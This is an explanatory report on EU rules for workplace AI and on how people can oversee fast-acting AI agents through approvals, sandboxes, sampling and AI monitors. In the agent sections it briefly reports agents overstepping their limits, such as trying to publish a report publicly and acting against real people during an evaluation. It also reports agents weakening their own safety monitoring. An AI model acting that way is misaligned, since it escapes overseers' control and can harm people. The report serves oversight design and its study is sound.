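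Most of the experts EU-OSHA consulted consider worker participation the basis for preventing harm. They also want employers to repeat the risk assessment periodically, with workers involved, because a system that learns may be safe at first and become harmful later. The agency acknowledges that empirical research on the subject is limited, so this advice rests more on expert judgement than on trials.

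#### What the AI Act requires of employers

The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it is meant to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, to monitor and evaluate their performance, or to help decide on promotion and dismissal. A tool that sends each order to the nearest free warehouse picker may fall outside the first category, since location is neither a trait nor obviously a behaviour. If the tool also reports how fast each picker walks, it probably falls under the second.

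Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system, but Article 26 gives workers no right to reject it or negotiate over it. The overseer who is supposed to protect workers' rights usually works for the manager who bought the system. The Act does allow stronger protections for workers through national laws or collective agreements.

#### What the Platform Work Directive adds

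The Platform Work Directive treats oversight of the system and review of individual decisions as separate duties. For oversight, a platform must evaluate at least every two years how its automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives. It must also provide enough competent people who can override the software. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed people's rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

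Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks. A courier with no other income who earns €90 a day, five days a week, would lose €900 during a two-week wait. If the platform infringed the courier's rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation.

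The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, but it sets no maximum number of deliveries per hour.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that all the others had missed it. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed laws by 1 December, and about half of the other 24 countries were still debating theirs, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The fourth country is apparently Lithuania, which is tagged alongside those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

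About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The delay matters to these workers because they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes part of national law. The Commission has urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). But unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, Stawiska reports.

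### A warehouse that sets picking rates

Suppose an online shop employs 120 pickers, who collect items for orders. Each night, software uses recent scans to set every picker's target in items per hour. Anyone who stays below target for two weeks gets a warning. The AI Act applies because the software evaluates individual performance, but the Platform Work Directive doesn't, because the pickers are ordinary employees.

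A manager can spot some bad targets with simple arithmetic. A picker with a target of 120 items an hour has 30 seconds per item. If the next item is 25 metres away, a picker who walks at 1.25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to reach it and has 10 seconds left to find, scan and pack it. If the average distance that day is 40 metres, walking alone takes 32 seconds per item, and the picker can meet the target only by running.

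Gradual increases are harder to notice. If the software set each month's target at the rate the typical picker reached the month before, the slower half would hurry to keep up, which would raise the typical rate and then the target. At 3% a month, each rise would look harmless, but the target would be 43% higher after a year.

The oversight could work like this. The triggers are illustrative, and the employer and the pickers' representatives would have to agree on them.

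| What is monitored | By whom | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picker's target and route | Shift manager, every shift | The route takes too long at walking pace, or the picker objects | Manager lowers the target that shift, with no mark on the picker's record |
| Missed breaks, near misses and very fast scanning | Safety officer, every week | Pickers miss breaks on more than 5% of shifts | Targets stay frozen until the officer finds the cause |
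| Average target, pain reports and injuries | Committee of managers and elected pickers, every month | Average target is 5% higher than at the last risk assessment | New risk assessment before any further rise |
| Warnings and dismissals | Trained personnel officer, every case | The software proposes either | Officer hears the picker and then decides |

Injury counts alone would make a poor trigger for the committee to act. If six in every hundred pickers are injured in a normal year, this warehouse would average about seven injuries a year. A threshold of 12 injuries would be reached by chance in about 6% of normal years. If faster targets raised the injury rate by half, the count would still reach 12 in only about 40% of years. Missed breaks and reports of pain give a much earlier warning because they are far more common.

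The scanners could provide another. In 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, described an indicator in Amazon's French warehouses that flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. An employer can interpret such a flag as the worker's mistake or as a sign that the target is too high. The table uses the second interpretation.

A US Senate committee's majority staff reported in December 2024 that Amazon's own researchers had linked faster work to more injuries, a conclusion Amazon rejects. Regardless of that dispute, the EU's framework directive already requires employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to relieve "work at a predetermined work-rate". But it gives no figure, so in practice the result depends on whether anyone on the monthly committee can reject a proposed pace. Works councils in Germany have a right of co-determination over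 technology that monitors performance, so a German employer would need their agreement or an arbitration ruling to use it. In a warehouse without a union or works council, the monthly committee exists only if management wants it.

### May standards regulate any of this?

KAN, the German occupational safety commission, thinks standards should mostly not cover working conditions, because EU law treats product safety and safety at work differently. Product safety rules rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and are fully harmonised, so a machine that is legal in Portugal is also legal in Poland. Rules on safety at work rest on Article 153 and set minimum requirements that each country may exceed. Product laws rely on harmonised standards for detail, but the directives on safety at work make no provision for them.

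Suppose a European standard allowed overseers to monitor a screen for four hours at a stretch. If a union asked for a two-hour limit, the employer could cite the standard as official European approval of four hours. A standard meant to set minimum protection would then start to limit what workers could negotiate. KAN therefore wants AI standards to address mainly providers, and employers only on the narrow points where the AI Act allows it.

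The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues that standards should not cover matters that employers and unions negotiate, sometimes with the government. It makes this argument in its part of CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a slide presentation for the standards bodies' own officers. Its examples include two international draft standards, one on workforce allocation and one on performance management. Software that sets picking rates both allocates workers and manages their performance.

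EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* takes the same position. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other civil society groups, insists that standards must remain technical tools and not interfere with workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining.

In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission lists the criteria it applies before giving a standard legal effect. One is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. The standard on quality management is an obvious exception, but a human oversight clause such as "the employer shall allow two minutes per CV" would probably fail this criterion.

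#### The case for common standards

Leaving everything to law and bargaining also has drawbacks. Many workers have no collective agreement. In Poland, for example, fewer than one in five are covered by one. A small employer may have nobody who knows how to assess software that sets the pace of work, and EU-OSHA notes that companies lack tools to help them do so. In its brief on worker management, the agency calls for "standardised technical procedures" for assessing the risks of AI-based systems.

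Standards can also give both sides of a negotiation the same facts. A union that wants shorter monitoring shifts has a stronger case if the provider had to use a common method to measure how the share of problems overseers catch changes after one, two and four hours. ISO 10075 shows this is possible, since one part of it covers how to measure mental strain.

Standards should probably cover what the product must do and how to measure its effects, while law and bargaining determine how much strain or speed is acceptable. The clause on CVs could then require the provider to state in the instructions how many CVs per hour its test recruiters handled and what share of errors they caught. An employer who demanded twice that speed would be going against written evidence. For picking software, a standard could require a maximum target that managers can lock and a record of every increase, while the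 employer and the pickers agree on the number.

KAN calls for reasonable explanations of AI decisions that may affect workers' safety and health, including decisions by systems that influence how humanely an employer designs the work. With such an explanation, a picker whose target has risen can dispute the specific reason for the increase.

Legislators can set limits where bargaining is weak. Since 2022, California has banned warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet, and employers there must give workers a written description of each quota.

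Even a measurement involves choices about what to count. An overseer who performs well for six months and then burns out would pass a test that counted only missed errors. Somebody who represents overseers therefore needs to take part when the committee chooses what to measure.

### Who writes the standards?

It is hard to find out who takes part in writing AI standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts on the committee for AI standards.

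The result doesn't settle the argument, because it groups together people with very different interests, and an independent expert may also be a consultant with industry clients. Outsiders can't check, because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform. The membership list doesn't give experts' professional affiliations, and the code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing one another's.

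The European Commission defends a central role for industry in writing standards, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of them. This argument is persuasive for testing a stop function but less so for deciding how to measure an overseer's strain, since overseers themselves usually have the most relevant experience.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more of civil society. She also made suggestions for more transparency. In April she had written to the Commission's president that the lack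 of public access to minutes and membership was a significant issue (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She does not say in the published summary of her decision whether large companies dominate the committee.

EU law on standardisation recognises one organisation each to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers. It leads the AI committee's task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several of the committee's working groups. ETUC's experts can join any working group, see the drafts and comment on them.

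They can't vote, however. Only the national standards bodies can, and ETUC doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 in CEN and CENELEC. ETUC may attach a formal opinion to a draft, but the opinion doesn't affect the ballot result. In its slides in the CEN and CENELEC presentation, ETUC calls this right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and says it rarely uses the right.

ETUC also has few people. The equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff and some 14 to 17 experts cover everything from face masks and wind turbines to AI. The European Commission puts ETUC's average EU operating grant for this work at €366,000 a year, or about €100,000 per staff post if none of it goes to experts' travel. ETUC describes the system as "pay to play". Unlike a union, a company that sends an engineer to a committee for three years can recover the cost from product sales.

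More money would help, but publishing the experts' affiliations and the minutes would cost less and might achieve more. The European Commission objects that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the standards. But a list of each expert's employer would hardly reduce those sales, and it would at least let a union see whether anyone who discussed the clause on overload had ever worked as an overseer.

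## Can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can follow?

People can't check every action of a busy group of AI agents, but they can still oversee the work. To do so, they have to decide in advance what the agents may do, approve the few actions that could cause serious or lasting harm, and use samples and automatic alerts to find problems in the rest. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from software development, where agents first came into wide use.

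### What changes when an AI system acts by itself

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

A CV-sorting tool gives a recruiter a ranking to accept or reject. Suppose the recruiter instead tells an agent to "find us a store manager". The agent might search three databases, write to 40 people, book interviews and turn down anyone who doesn't reply by Friday. No single step is obviously the one a person should check. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes such work as a stream of small actions that may each be low-stakes but can have severe combined effects.

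An agent's actions also take effect outside the system. A ranking has no effect until somebody uses it, but a rejection email reaches the applicant at once. If one agent searches for candidates, another scores them and a third writes the emails, the recruiter may see only the emails, which won't show whether the search missed half the candidates.

A loosely stated goal lets the agent choose how to reach it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude Code, its programming agent, couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked.

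### Six seconds per action

Suppose one reviewer has to approve every action of 20 agents, and each agent takes 30 actions an hour. That makes 600 actions an hour, which leaves six seconds for each if the reviewer takes no breaks. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can handle four agents, so all 20 need five reviewers, or ten if the agents become twice as fast.

The quality of review would probably collapse before the reviewer ran out of time. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 600 requests an hour, a reviewer would reach 50 in five minutes.

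The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers do. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these approvals. But research on lost vigilance would predict the decline over a session, and the decline is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

### How people supervise agents now

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions are probably safe. When the agent presents a plan for the whole task, however, users reject 39% of the plans. People seem to engage much more with a plan they can understand than with a line of code they have to interpret. (They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, so 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.)

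Other studies suggest that many approvals provide little oversight. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do.

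Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

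That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of protection. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, so a provider shouldn't count these questions as a safeguard without testing them.

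Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67% on complex ones. These figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and people have since given agents longer tasks.

### What could a standard require instead?

#### Approval for the few actions that matter

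The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions and for behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Examples include permanently deleting data, making a payment and opening a database outside the agent's normal work.

Perhaps very few actions need this. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, the 20 agents would produce about five such actions an hour, and the reviewer would have 12 minutes for each. An AI model made the estimate by looking at actions one at a time, so it could not detect a series of small, reversible changes that added up to lasting harm. A standard would need to require the provider to look for such combinations.

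IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, divided its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. Its agent handles 60% of them, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, and an engineer decides whether to apply it. The agent doesn't act on the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The account shows that a company can work this way, but it gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how safe the result is.

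IMDA wants requests for approval to be short and to make the risk clear, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action.

#### Permissions, spending and time

Limits set in advance work even when nobody is watching. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and enforcing this through access controls instead of written instructions to the agent. An agent with no access to the payroll can't change anyone's salary, even if it misunderstands its task.

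A "sandbox" is a closed-off environment where an agent can work without affecting other systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside one cut permission requests by 84%. It also notes that this protects users only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

Users can also give lasting permission within a boundary, such as "only send emails to addresses at this company". In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often with requests of this kind as with ordinary ones. All the permissions they granted this way had a limit, whereas the ordinary "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

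But a good rule may stop fitting when the situation changes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites this problem from a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. For example, permission to email suppliers is harmless while an agent confirms delivery dates, but risky once the agent starts negotiating prices.

A spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. If each of the 600 actions could be a purchase of up to €100, the agents could spend €60,000 in an hour without exceeding the limit on any single purchase. In another of IMDA's cases, the data company Terminal 3 caps the total bank transfer each month before its payroll agent starts. The human resources director also specifies which employees' records the agent may use, and the permission covers only that month.

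Expiry dates like this are a simple way to prompt a person to reconsider the arrangement regularly, though that person may renew it without reviewing it.

#### Samples

A reviewer who checks a random 5% of the 600 actions looks at 30 an hour. This would catch a single harmful action only one time in 20. If an agent made the same mistake 60 times, the reviewer would see at least one case about 95% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated mistakes but likely to miss rare ones. Dayos relies on a biweekly audit of this kind only for the requests its agent handles alone, all of which are reversible.

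The table shows what one reviewer would face under four arrangements, assuming that the 20 agents match Anthropic's figures. That assumption may not hold for other kinds of work.

| Arrangement | Items per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 600 | 6 seconds |
| Approve what a sandbox doesn't cover (16%) | 96 | 38 seconds |
| Review a random 5% afterwards | 30 | 2 minutes |
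| Approve only irreversible actions (0.8%) | 5 | 12 minutes |

#### Alerts from other AI systems

It is now typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor can block an action, pause the agent or call a person.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did, and its performance didn't fall during long sessions. The check has since become the default for many users. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

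The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval, but points to the 11% that the check missed. If the 20 agents attempted five dangerous actions a day, one would get through about every two days. Anthropic's post gives no rate for safe actions that the check wrongly blocked. If it blocked 1% of them, the agents would trigger about 48 false alarms in an eight-hour day. A standard should require both rates, as it should for a human overseer.

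#### Logs and undoing

A log shows what an agent did, but reversing the action usually requires a saved copy of whatever the agent changed. If an agent deletes 300 customer records, people can use the log to identify them and the copy to restore them, but they can't use either to unsend an email.

When several agents are involved, undoing one agent's action may not be enough. If one agent enters a wrong price and another sends 200 quotes based on it, correcting the price leaves 200 customers with a wrong offer. The log therefore has to show how the agents' actions are connected. IMDA recommends recording every step and making sure nobody can delete records of failures, though it notes that agents produce so many logs that people struggle to learn anything from them.

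### What did official bodies propose in 2026?

Singapore has gone furthest. It launched its framework on 22 January, as its digital ministry announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). It revised the framework in May after more than 60 companies had commented. IMDA says that continuous human oversight of all agents' work "becomes impractical at scale". It also advises organisations to track how often people override agents and how quickly they respond. Very few overrides, or very fast responses, may mean that reviewers are approving everything.

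IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. A standard could adopt this rule almost word for word, and an assessor could test it by disconnecting the supervisor's screen. Most of the framework is harder to test because it gives no figures for a suspicious override rate or an adequate sample. A standard would need those figures, though guidance like IMDA's does not.

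In the United States, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme in February to support industry-led standards, openly developed protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The announcement doesn't mention human oversight, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST asked about human supervision, rules for escalating problems and ways to monitor agents in an accompanying request for information. Identity also matters for oversight, because nobody can hold the right person answerable if the log doesn't show which agent acted and for whom.

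AISI has had to apply such measures to its own tests. In August it reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered their design.

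### Do Article 14 and the draft standard fit agents?

Article 14 covers agents only if they count as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under it, while one that writes a company's website would not. Most of the evidence on approvals therefore concerns agents that the article doesn't cover.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers Article 14 naive about agents, because its list of abilities assumes that people can understand the relevant behaviour in real time and halt or reverse an agent's actions. This criticism is fair if the overseer has to follow each action. But Article 14 probably also allows oversight by a person who watches overall patterns and can suspend all the agents. Such an overseer would probably reduce risk more than one who clicks 600 times an hour.

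*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the question as open. It argues that either Article 14 allows oversight through later audits and general supervision, or legislators may need to change the requirement. It also says the European standard, which it identifies as prEN 18229-1, must define effective oversight for chains of agents whose intermediate results no person sees. The international draft guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, doesn't address such chains as a whole.

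Human oversight now has its own part of the draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, which looks more adaptable than the article. Its three families of measures allow for sampling, alerts and a person watching a dashboard, and one clause covers cases where real-time intervention is infeasible. Its clause titles don't show whether the overseer's task is to watch one agent or the whole group. This matters because a provider could test its overseers with one agent and sell the product to customers who run 20.

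A standard could require a trial, run with the largest number of agents the provider allows, that measures how many deliberately planted errors the whole oversight arrangement stops in time. Some of these errors should be actions that are harmless individually and harmful only in combination. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that researchers still need to develop tested measures for overseeing several agents, so any pass mark would be provisional.

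### Is oversight by AI still human control?

Like any automatic safeguard, an AI system that monitors another is not human oversight by itself. Gaube and colleagues' definition allows technology to support oversight but still requires at least one person to monitor and intervene.

The case for counting the whole arrangement as human control is that people often control work they don't watch. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* compares this to how a manager sets goals and limits beforehand and assesses the results afterwards. In its main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. She specifies what is confidential, which requests the agent may decline and what it must refer to her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the rules. Her rules let the agent respond to her long-term reasons, such as protecting unpublished work, even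 though she never sees most of the messages.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison has a limit. An employee picks up an organisation's values from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why a rule matters. A person overseeing an agent cannot rely on either, so they have to write down much more. The rules may leave something out, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not follow them, or the person may inspect the results carelessly.

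The paper holds the person answerable regardless of fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair for someone who chose the agent and its limits, but much less fair for an employee who inherited both from a manager.

Based on Anthropic's figures, having a person approve each action as well as running an automatic check seems to add little safety. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Adding their approval would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People probably contribute more by setting limits, judging plans and testing the check.

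There are also good reasons not to leave the monitoring to AI. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents using its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In December 2026, AISI reported that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

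People can also direct an agent in name only. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant permission requests is often an AI reviewer over which users have little or no control. If a hospital can't see or change the rules such a reviewer applies, its staff are hardly directing the reviewer. Anthropic gives organisations some control over its reviewer by letting them add actions it must always refuse.

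An AI monitor can therefore be part of human control if assigned people set its rules, regularly test it with planted errors, review a sample of the actions it allows and blocks, and can suspend the agents without the monitor's approval. The monitor should be able to stop an action but not expand an agent's permissions, and the agents should have no access to its settings. If the assigned people don't have time for this work, the company should run fewer agents.
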